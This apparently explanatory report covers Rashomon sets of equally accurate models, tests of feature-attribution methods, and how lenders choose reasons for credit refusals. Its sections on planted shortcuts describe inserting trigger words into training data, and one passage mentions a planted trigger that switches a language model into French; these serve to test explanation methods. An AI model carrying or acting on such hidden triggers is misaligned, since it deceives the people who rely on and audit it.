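A *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a stated margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman named the underlying effect in 2001 after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, write the definition as

{f in F : R(f) ≤ R(f_ref) + ε},

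where F is the kind of model we are considering, R is the expected error, f_ref is the best model and ε is the margin. In the lender's example, the best error is 2%. If the margin is 5% of that, we accept errors of up to 2.1%, and the set contains exactly the four rules above.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much each model in such a set depends on a feature. Their model reliance is a ratio:

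model reliance = error after replacing the feature with another person's value ÷ original error.

A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't make the model less accurate. They then take the lowest and highest ratios over all the models in the Rashomon set. The table shows the ratios for the four rules.

| Rule | A, late payment | B, debt | C, card balance | D, no automatic payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
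| (A or B) and C | 10 | 4.8 | 15.5 | 1 |
| (D or B) and C | 1 | 4.8 | 15.5 | 10 |
| (A or D or B) and C | 5.5 | 4.6 | 16 | 5.5 |
| ((A and D) or B) and C | 5.5 | 5 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Range | 1 to 10 | 4.6 to 5 | 15 to 16 | 1 to 10 |

For example, replacing A at random in the first rule raises its error from 2% to 20%, which gives a ratio of 10.

The range for B stays well above 1, so every rule in the set relies on B, including one that we can't inspect. The range for A starts at 1, so at least one rule does as well without A. The original rule's reliance on A is still certain, because that rule has a ratio of exactly 10 for A and 1 for D, whatever other rules exist.

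The ranges for A and D also don't show how the two are connected. The 80% in the earlier table means that a good model needs at least one of them, although the ranges, read separately, suggest that it might need neither. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for groups of correlated features as well as for single ones.

The margin can change the conclusion even when the applicants and the original rule stay the same. The best rule without B is right 93.5% of the time. If we accept any model within five percentage points of the best, the set includes this rule, and the range for B now starts at 1.

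A model can use a feature and still have a ratio of 1. Suppose a rule settles the disputed 4% by looking at the last digit of the application number. It is still right 98% of the time, and scrambling the digits doesn't raise its error, because the original digits did no better than chance on the disputed cases. But changing the digit changes some people's decisions, so the model relies on it in this report's sense. Counting changed decisions would reveal this reliance, which comparing error rates misses.

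### Listing the good models

With four yes-or-no features, we could find the good rules by hand. Larger problems need a method that finds the good models without examining all the bad ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) gives such a method for small decision trees, which classify people through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The paper notes that even with only ten features and four levels of questions, a Rashomon set can contain more than a trillion trees.

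SORTD scores each decision tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for every endpoint, and lists the trees from best to worst. It builds them from sorted lists of smaller trees. Suppose the first question splits the data in two, and the two best trees for the left side add 0.10 and 0.40 to the score, while the two best for the right side add 0.10 and 0.32. The best complete tree scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next uses the second-best tree on the right and scores 0.42, and the one after that uses the second-best tree on the left instead and scores 0.50. SORTD works out each combination only when it is needed, so the user can stop after a hundred trees or a million.

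On 30 datasets, SORTD was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS, the previous leading method, at producing the same sets of up to a million trees. TreeFARMS doesn't produce its trees in order of quality, so a search that runs out of time may miss the best ones.

Arslan and colleagues also tested how many trees a user needs. They scored each feature by how much worse the list of trees became without it, and used the scores from the best 10,000 trees as the reference. To compare the five most important features from a shorter list with the reference five, they divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The result was at least 0.8 on 19 of 29 datasets with the best tree alone, and on 26 with the best 100. The full ranking was less stable, and its correlation with the reference ranking reached 0.7 on only 5 datasets with one tree and 17 with 100. A hundred trees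 are thus usually enough to find the main features, but not to rank all the features.

For models that add up weighted features, Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, list subsets of features rather than individual models. If a model may use at most k features, they keep every subset S for which

best loss using only S ≤ (1 + ε) × best loss overall.

Their search repeatedly splits the possible subsets into those with and without a given feature. For each group, it calculates a loss that no member can beat, and it discards the group if even that loss is outside the margin. By handling thousands of groups at once on a graphics processor, the search found the best ten of 1,000 features for a linear model in 24 seconds. An earlier method that used the same kind of hardware but handled one group at a time took 1,122 seconds. These times are for finding and certifying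 the single best subset. A search for a whole Rashomon set discards fewer groups, so it should take longer.

Liu and Lodi tried the collection on artificial data with 1,000 features, in which neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9 and the true features were spaced a hundred apart. Of the about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features, they kept the 1,000 best. Most of the features that appeared often were the true ones. But feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, a true feature, and the two received similar importance scores. Someone who saw only the best model could easily have taken 599 for a feature that affects the outcome. The collection shows that 599 and 600 are almost interchangeable in the data, but it doesn't show which is the true feature, which Liu and Lodi knew only because they had created the data.

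### How much the list depends on what we compare

A Rashomon set contains only the kinds of model we search. Ewald and colleagues searched six learning methods together, including neural networks, boosted trees and linear models. They kept the settings whose error was within 5% of the best overall. Training a model for every setting would be slow, so their method trains some and predicts the error of the rest. It then tries the settings that would most reduce uncertainty about which belong in the set.

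The first set of models for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, contained only small decision trees. Across these trees, the importance of two features about prior offences ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 marks the most important feature in a model. For one of these features, most values were close to 0 or 1. In the set that mixed different kinds of model, most values for that feature were between 0.25 and 0.6.

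The wide range among the trees partly reflects how the data were divided into features. Both features come from the same count of prior offences, so a tree that uses one gains less from the other. The range would probably be much narrower if we treated them as a group, but this is an inference, because Ewald and colleagues report the features separately.

They also found that no small tree was accurate enough to enter the mixed set on two other datasets, one on breast cancer and one on car evaluation. A study limited to trees would have described disagreements there among models that nobody looking for accuracy would choose.

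The range also depends on which features the dataset contains. If the lender had never recorded late payments, (D or B) and C would be the only rule with 98% accuracy, and D would have a model reliance of 10 in every good model. Adding late payments lowers the bottom of D's range to 1.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, show the same effect in real credit data. They measure reliance as the difference between the two errors instead of the ratio, so 0 means no reliance. When the percentage of an applicant's accounts with a balance was the only feature, its range of importance was entirely above 0. As they added other features, that range came to include 0, but the range for another feature, an external risk estimate, stayed above 0.

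Their method tries to allow for features that nobody recorded. The user guesses how inaccurate a model could be if it were right for people with one value of the missing feature but were applied to everyone. The method then widens the Rashomon set to include all models up to that error and reports the range of importance across them. The result depends on the user's guess, which can't be checked against the data. It also describes how the features relate to the outcome in the world. A finished model can't use a feature it never received, so someone auditing that model doesn't need to allow for missing ones.

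### Choosing a model for its explanation

If several models are equally accurate, the developer can choose one because its explanation looks good. The lender might prefer the rule that uses late payments because refused applicants will find it more reasonable. That choice is harmless if the lender really uses the rule and explains it faithfully. It becomes misleading if the lender presents late payments as a discovery about what causes defaults and doesn't mention that an equally accurate rule uses automatic payments instead.

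Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, call this practice "x-hacking" and propose a measure of how far a set of models allows it. For each feature, they calculate the share of good models that rank it among their k most important, then subtract the largest share from 1. They say a result of 0 means that nobody can manipulate the explanation without choosing a less accurate model.

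The lender's four rules show that this is too optimistic. All of them rank the card balance first, so the largest share is 1 and the measure is 0. But agreement on the first feature doesn't stop the lender from choosing whether the explanation lists the late payment or the lack of an automatic payment second. The range of model reliance for each feature would expose the problem.

Woźnica and colleagues applied their measure to AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train and compare many models automatically, on 28 datasets. H2O produced smaller sets of good models but less stable explanations. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they limited H2O to 20 models when it ran out of memory and had to measure importance in different ways for some types of model. The results support the claim that the choice of software can affect the explanation more strongly than the claim that one program's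 approach is safer.

### Gene signatures for breast cancer

A well-known example of equally good subsets comes from breast cancer research. In the early 2000s, several groups published lists of genes whose activity predicted whether a patient's cancer would spread. The lists predicted outcomes reasonably well but had almost no genes in common. Differences in patients, laboratory equipment and statistical methods could all have contributed to the small overlap.

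Ein-Dor and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled out these explanations by using one dataset and one method and changing only which patients they used to choose the genes. The lists still varied greatly, and many of them predicted equally well. They attributed the variation to the data: many genes are correlated with survival, the correlations differ little in strength, and they fluctuate a lot from one group of patients to another. A method that keeps the top 70 genes is therefore choosing among many genes with nearly equal correlations.

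*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared 47 published signatures with random sets of genes of the same size. Of the published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random ones, and 11 were worse than the median random one. A signature that another group had derived from people's laughter after a meal was significantly associated with the outcome, as were more than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes.

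Their explanation is that the activity of much of the genome rises and falls with the rate of cell division, which is itself related to the outcome. When they adjusted the data for a measure of cell division, almost all of the associations disappeared for both published and random signatures. The genes in most of these lists were proxies for cell division.

A hospital that uses a 70-gene test relies on those genes, but the list doesn't show that they drive the disease or that other genes are irrelevant. A list that predicts no better than a random list of the same size gives no reason to single out its genes.

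### Pixels that work for only one network

Carter and colleagues' image experiments show that we may learn little about one model from another model's subset. The researchers took the sparse CIFAR-10 images made for one ResNet18 network, which keep 5% of the pixels, and gave them to three other networks.

| Network given the selected pixels | Correct |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 used to select them | 94.8% |
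| Another ResNet18 with the same design | 25.8% |
| ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| VGG16 | 27.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the pixels carry over slightly. Carter and colleagues think the results suggest that a network could learn to rely on many different patterns in these images, and that the classification task is "highly underdetermined". On this view, the networks are like the lender's rules, which are equally accurate but use different features.

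However, the search chose these pixels because one network responded strongly to them against a blank background. Another network may fail because it reacts differently to the blank background, even if it uses much the same parts of a complete image. The networks behave more alike on complete images. Each ResNet18 is right about 95% of the time, so two of them must both be right on at least 90% of the test set.

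The low transfer isn't evidence against the subsets as descriptions of the first network, since an explanation can be faithful to one model without applying to another. It also doesn't show that the networks use different pixels in complete images. To test that, we could replace the first network's selected pixels with colours from other photographs, leave the rest of each image intact, and compare how often each network changes its answer. As a control, we would replace an equal number of random pixels in the same way. If only the first network changed its answers more often than in the control, that would be good evidence that it relies on pixels the others don't need.

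## Trying the method on models whose reliance is known

Nobody knows which pixels the CIFAR-10 networks use in complete images, so we can't say how often the search for their subsets picked the wrong ones. To measure a selection method's errors, we need a model whose reliance we already know. We run the method on that model and count the used features it misses and the unused features it reports. The usual scores are

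recall = used features reported ÷ all used features

precision = used features reported ÷ all features reported.

The loan model can serve as a test case, because its formula shows that it relies on A, B and C and ignores D.

| Features reported | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| {A,B,C} | 100% | 100% |
| {A,B,C,D} | 100% | 75% |
| {B,C} | 67% | 100% |
| {C,D} | 33% | 50% |

The third row loses points even though {B,C} is a correct minimal subset for the applicant with all four features. The scoring should match the claim made for the method. If the claim is only that it finds enough features to preserve a decision, we should score it against the list of minimal subsets, and {B,C} passes.

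### Classifiers limited to ten words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran an early test of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, a method that fits a sparse linear model around one input. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, using at most ten words for any one review. LIME then listed ten words per review and recovered, on average, more than 90% of the words the classifier used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change their predictions.

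These figures measure recall, which doesn't fall when a method reports unused words, so a method that listed every word in the review would always score 100%. The classifiers used at most ten words per review, and one might use only four in a short review. If LIME listed those four and six others, its recall would be 100% and its precision 40%.

Decision trees also raise a problem with the answer key. The natural key for a tree is the set of features it checks on the way to its answer, which can depend on the order of the checks. If we write the loan formula as a tree that checks C, then A, and then B only if A is absent, the key for the applicant with all four features is {A,C}. If the tree checks B before A, the key is {B,C}. The two trees make the same decision for every applicant, but a method that reports {B,C} has a recall of 50% on the first and 100% on the second. A key based on what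 changes the output avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how we write the formula.

Even so, an answer key taken from the model is much better than one taken from people. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained a sparse linear model on handwritten digits so that they could read the correct explanation from its weights. The explanation scored 100% on the Pointing Game, a popular test of whether the top-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. They then changed the weights so that the top-left pixel contributed most to every digit's score, and equally to each. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game result fell to 0%, even though the explanation read from the new weights was also correct.

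Their example also shows that the key depends on which output we explain. Raising every digit's score equally never changes which digit scores highest, so the altered model relies on the corner pixel for its scores but not for its choice of digit.

### Planting a word that fixes the label

Small transparent models may not behave like the networks that people want to audit. The alternative is to train an ordinary network on data with a planted *shortcut*, a feature that we add ourselves and that settles the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text:

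1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a made-up word that always means "positive".
2. Copy some real examples, insert the word at a random position, and give each copy the label that the word dictates, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the training data.
3. Train one network on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both networks on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
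5. Run the selection method on the first network.
6. Count how many of its top-ranked words belong to the shortcut.

Step 4 checks that the network learned the shortcut. The networks trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly. Those trained on the original data labelled only 50% correctly, which shows that nothing in the texts besides the shortcut predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the planted words did little harm to the networks' performance on their normal task.

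Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut: a single word, a word that affects the label only if a second word is present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. For the last two, they also inserted one of the words alone into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither word was evidence by itself. The table gives the precision of five methods on short film reviews, for BERT (a 2018 language model from Google) and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network. Each method selected as many words as the shortcut contained, so precision and recall are equal.

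| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
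| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how a tiny change in each number affects the output. Summarising these effects by their overall size finds nearly every planted word in BERT, while averaging them misses more than half, probably because positive and negative effects cancel. On the LSTM, even the better version finds only about one of the two words in a pair. The other may be far down the ranking. In a test on Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go through 26 words on average to find both parts of the word-in-context shortcut.

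Other settings mattered as much, including the reference input for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from that reference to the real input. On long film reviews with a one-word shortcut, precision for BERT was 0.99 with a reference made of mask symbols and 0.28 with one made of padding symbols. A claim to have validated integrated gradients is therefore incomplete unless it includes the reference and the type of network. All the figures come from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

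### Images with random labels

A planted feature provides a known answer for testing the method only if the network needs that feature to succeed. Suppose the lender adds a column E to its files that always equals the decision, then trains a network on them. The network could achieve perfect accuracy either by using E or by computing (A or B) and C. If the lender instead replaces the decisions with coin tosses and sets E to match them, the network has to use E because no other column predicts the decisions.

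Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, applied this idea to photographs of birds. They took pairs of similar species and gave each photograph a random label. They then altered part of each photograph with a positive label, for example by blurring it or adding a watermark. A network that ignored the alteration would be right no more than half the time on average. Of their hundred networks, they kept the 70 that were right on more than 95% of new photographs. With 200 test photographs, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

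An earlier benchmark did not use random labels. It paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. Networks did well on the backgrounds alone, so the benchmark counted the background as the correct explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those data, it also did well on the animals alone, so the background wasn't the only possible explanation.

SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods tested. It placed 69% of the credit inside the altered region. A random map would have placed about 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the image on average. The methods usually found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence caused a negative prediction. SHAP also did better on obvious watermarks than on faint ones, although people need help mainly with the faint ones.

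Zhou and colleagues may have been too strict in expecting nearly 100% of the credit to fall inside the region. High accuracy proves that a network uses the alteration, but the rest of the photograph could still shift its confidence slightly, and these methods explain a score rather than just the label. The 31-point shortfall is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but we shouldn't count all of it as error.

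They also tested selectors on beer reviews with random labels. In the easier version, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Nearly all the selectors chose almost exactly these words. In the harder version, only the articles in one half of the review followed the label, and those in the other half were chosen at random. The selectors still chose articles almost exclusively, but they missed some that mattered and included others that didn't. A developer would reasonably conclude that the model used articles throughout the review. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, did far worse. In the easier version, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention.

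### Did the answer come from the document or from memory?

A similar test for language models controls where the answer can come from. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. One document put the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model must have used the document if it answers "Ankara", and has answered from memory if it answers "Newport". The researchers then measured how well the five highest word scores from each method revealed whether the model had used the document or its memory. They tested five models of up to 7 billion parameters, the newest from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024.

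With one contradictory document, deleting each word in turn removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source in the median case. Integrated gradients and attention weights removed only about 9%, though Sun and colleagues note that both do well on the usual faithfulness tests. So a method can pass tests that keep or delete words and still give little information about whether the model used the document.

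With two documents, the best method was the paper's own, MechLight, which removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which one supplied the answer. MechLight finds the attention head (one of the many units that pass information between words) that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and highlights the words that head attends to. All the methods were biased towards one position. In long inputs, MechLight and attention weights tended to highlight the first document even when the answer came from the second, while word deletion and integrated gradients did the reverse.

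MechLight's results need some caution because it uses one head for answers from the document and another for answers from memory. Its scores could therefore reveal the source through the choice of head, much as an encoding selector reveals the answer through its choice of features. The answer key is also weaker for answers from memory. The answer "Ankara" proves that the model used the document, but a model that answers "Newport" may have used it too, because the document could have lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer.

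### Changing features inside the model

Researchers also select features inside a model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers did not plant them, but they can change one directly, measure the effect on the output, and check attribution scores against that effect.

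Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, using sentences from film reviews. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a sentence's sentiment from the model's internal features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probes' predictions. They then strengthened 116 features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The rank correlation between the scores and the size of these effects was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance but are too weak to identify the important features reliably. SHAP's scores didn't predict the direction of the effects at all.

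The attribution methods' scores correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe) than with the measured effects. Agreement between several methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the internal features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.792 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word.

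The SHAP scores explain the probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP is a poor method. A probe can predict sentiment from internal features that GPT-2 barely uses, just as D predicts the loan model's refusals. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared probes with gradients of the model's own output in four setups based on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They set internal features to zero one at a time and looked at those whose removal had some effect. The gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probes did so in 17% to 35%. Guo and colleagues also prove that ordinary prompts can't in general establish which features a model uses, because two models may respond identically to every observed prompt but differently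 once we change a feature in a way that those prompts never do.

Even an explanation of the right model can pick out parts that contribute to the output without controlling the behaviour being studied. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, compares each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of disrupting that component. In one example, the last layers made the largest contributions, but disrupting them had almost no effect, while disrupting the first two layers had the largest effects. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar problem with a planted behaviour, where a trigger makes a model switch to French. A feature in a late layer can get a high score because it helps to produce the French words, even when changing it doesn't control the switch.

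Scores and effects sometimes agree. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of an image model, changing the top-scoring internal features moved the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features. The changes to the top-scoring features were about four times larger, but their effect per unit of change was still nearly ten times greater.

### How much an easy test proves

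A planted shortcut is simpler than most of what a model learns. It always determines the label, it occupies only one or two words or one patch of an image, and no other feature can replace it. Without a planted shortcut, a model may rely on dozens of correlated features, each with a small effect. The results of Bastings and colleagues partly support this objection, because several methods that found single planted words almost perfectly did much worse at finding pairs.

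Natural shortcuts can be as crude as planted ones. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of the words it used was "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects. A planted word is a fair imitation of this kind of fault. Sarpong and Commey add that it provides a controlled record of what the model relies on, which human labels can't.

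Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis, in which researchers train models that are certain to use known features and check that the planned method finds them. If the method misses a feature that determines every label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler ones. However, a case that is easy for the model can be hard for the method. A perfect shortcut makes a network certain of its answer, and its gradients may then shrink almost to zero. A gradient method might therefore miss the planted feature but do better on less certain predictions. The failure would still matter, because an auditor using the method would overlook the strongest shortcuts. Passing the dry run is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only the kinds of reliance that someone thought to plant.

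The lender can make the dry run harder by including the difficulties it expects. It could add four random columns, E, F, G and H, to its files, with H equal to E in 90% of files, and train a network on decisions that follow the rule (E or F) and G. A method that reports H has mistaken a proxy for a feature the network uses, and one that never reports F has missed a substitute. The network type, removal rule and list length should match the real audit. To check that the network learned the rule, the lender should test it on files in which E and H differ, F is absent and G is present, because a network that uses H instead of E will still be right on 96% of files overall if the columns are as common as their counterparts in the loan model.

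## Choosing a test and stating the result: reasons for refusing credit

A lender whose method has passed a dry run still has to choose a test for the explanations of real refusals, and two reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has both features 1 and 2, or both features 3 and 4, and an applicant has all four. With zeros as replacements, {1,2} passes the keep-only test because those two features are enough for a refusal, but it fails the deletion test because features 3 and 4 still produce one. {1,3} fails the keep-only test but passes the deletion test, because keeping only those two features or deleting them leaves neither pair complete, so the applicant gets the loan either way.

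### Three tests with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity) can all disagree with one another. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a number. To compute its simplest form, we remove each feature alone, subtract the feature's number from the resulting fall in the output, and average the squared differences.

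The proof uses one model with four yes-or-no features. The model outputs 20 when all four are on, and removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin and colleagues score three explanations, each of which selects the two features to which it assigns the highest numbers.

| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Selected subset | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
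|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | {1,2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | {2,3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | {3,4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its two selected features alone give an output of only 1. Turning on a feature never lowers the model's output, so the model isn't a strange one.

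Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published tests into three groups, according to what each test assumes the explanation to mean.

| Assumed meaning | What the test does | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers predict changes in the output | Changes some features and compares the result with their numbers | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The output depends on the selected features | Deletes or disturbs those features and looks for a large change | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
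| The selected features are enough | Keeps or restores those features and looks for a high score, or disturbs the others and looks for little change | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Tests in the same group can also disagree. If disturbing a word makes the model more confident in its answer, the word gains credit under the prediction gap, which counts changes in either direction, but loses credit under comprehensiveness, which gives credit only when confidence drops.

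### Different claims or unreliable measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of this disagreement comes from the explanations. As the first section explained, a subset of features reported on its own could be a claim about dependence or about sufficiency. No test can settle which meaning is right, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

Other researchers blame the tests. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some of these tests are too unreliable for real use. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychology to tests of image explanations and found that the tests didn't measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues cite both. On this view, we should repair or discard the bad tests rather than look for a use that suits each one.

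The rankings in the examples above conflict even though we can calculate every score exactly, so unreliable measurement can't explain the conflict. But a test can still be unreliable when the lender has chosen the right claim to test. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that raised comprehensiveness scores without changing any answer on a complete text, so a lender that rightly cares about dependence could get a misleading score. The lender has to decide what to claim in its explanation, and then check that claim on realistic files.

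The case for a shared standard behind all eight tests is also weaker than it looks, because Shanklin and colleagues consider only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and the eight tests can't prove them wrong.

### The rules for credit refusals

In the United States, a creditor that refuses an application must give the applicant its principal reasons or explain the right to ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, publishes an official interpretation of the regulation, which includes these rules:

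- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may simply say "length of residence".

Under these rules, "no automatic payment" (D) can't be a reason for the loan model's refusals, however well it predicts them, because the model never scores it. A notice based on {A,C} would mention only scored factors but leave out the debt in collections. The rules don't cover whether a factor counts as a principal reason if another could replace it. A notice has room for four reasons, so the lender can avoid this question by naming the late payment, the debt and the card balance.

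Recent changes to federal policy have left these rules in place. The CFPB stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, but withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much else. A new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programs. The effects test had allowed claims against practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the test had been in the regulation since 1977, and links its removal to an executive order of April 2025.

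The CFPB's November 2025 and August 2026 texts contain the same sentence about factors "actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues point out that the new rule also keeps the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Congress intended the notices partly to discourage such treatment, reasoning that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the explanation is faithful, since otherwise a lender whose model used an applicant's sex could report a harmless reason.

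### Dividing the score among the reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, work with a model's log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The procedure has four steps:

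1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch changes the log-odds. Average each factor's changes over every possible order.
4. Report the factors with the largest averages.

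These averages are Shapley values with a fixed reference. If there are two factors, with values x1 and x2 for the applicant and r1 and r2 for the reference, the first factor's share is

½ [f(x1, x2) − f(r1, x2)] + ½ [f(x1, r2) − f(r1, r2)].

The factors' shares add up to the difference between the applicant's log-odds and the reference's. A feature the model doesn't use gets no share, as the regulation requires.

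Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a neural network trained on 40,000 simulated credit card customers. They refused any applicant whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 85.8%, compared with 1.6% for the approved reference. When they treated the ten features separately, the largest shares of the difference went to the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85) and the amount past due (1.71), so a notice giving two reasons would have cited late payments twice. When they combined the features into five factors, late payments received 4.48 of the total difference of 5.91, and the second reason became the age of the applicant's credit history, with 1.79.

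Grouping also avoids some impossible inputs, such as a mix of two profiles that has four late accounts but nothing past due. It can't prevent impossible combinations across different factors.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

The choice of reference can reverse the order of the reasons. In the loan model, a reference with no adverse features gives the card balance two-thirds of the credit for the refusal, as shown in an earlier section. But the lender also approves people who have a high card balance and neither a late payment nor a debt. If the reference is one of them, the card balance gets no credit, because both people have a high one, and the late payment and the debt get half each. If the reference is someone approved with a late payment and a debt but no high card balance, the card balance gets all the credit.

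The official interpretation mentions comparing the applicant with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants, but requires neither. Shanklin and colleagues favour an approved reference close to the cutoff, because a notice should explain where the application fell short of the standard for approval. The reference in the Wells Fargo demonstration had a 1.6% probability of default, far below the 25% cutoff, but the procedure works with any reference.

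Even when the comparison group is limited to applicants near the cutoff, there are many ways to choose it. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compared each refused applicant in a simulation with 50 applicants who had only just passed. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) Switching between choosing the 50 at random and choosing them by similarity to the refused applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the lender's model with the true risk of default, changed it for only about 7%.

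The table shows the three largest factors for one applicant, who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit.

| Factor | Share, random comparison group | Share, similar comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The random group used 53% of its credit on average, the same as the applicant, so credit use didn't count against the applicant. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment, but the group used only 27% of its credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. They add that the Shapley calculation can't show which group is appropriate.

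The last row shows the problem with naming a factor without saying how it counted. Compared with the random group, the age of the credit history is the second-largest reason, although the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulation was built to give younger files a lower risk when credit use was high, so the long history counted slightly against this applicant. A notice that said only "length of credit history" would make almost anyone think the history was too short.

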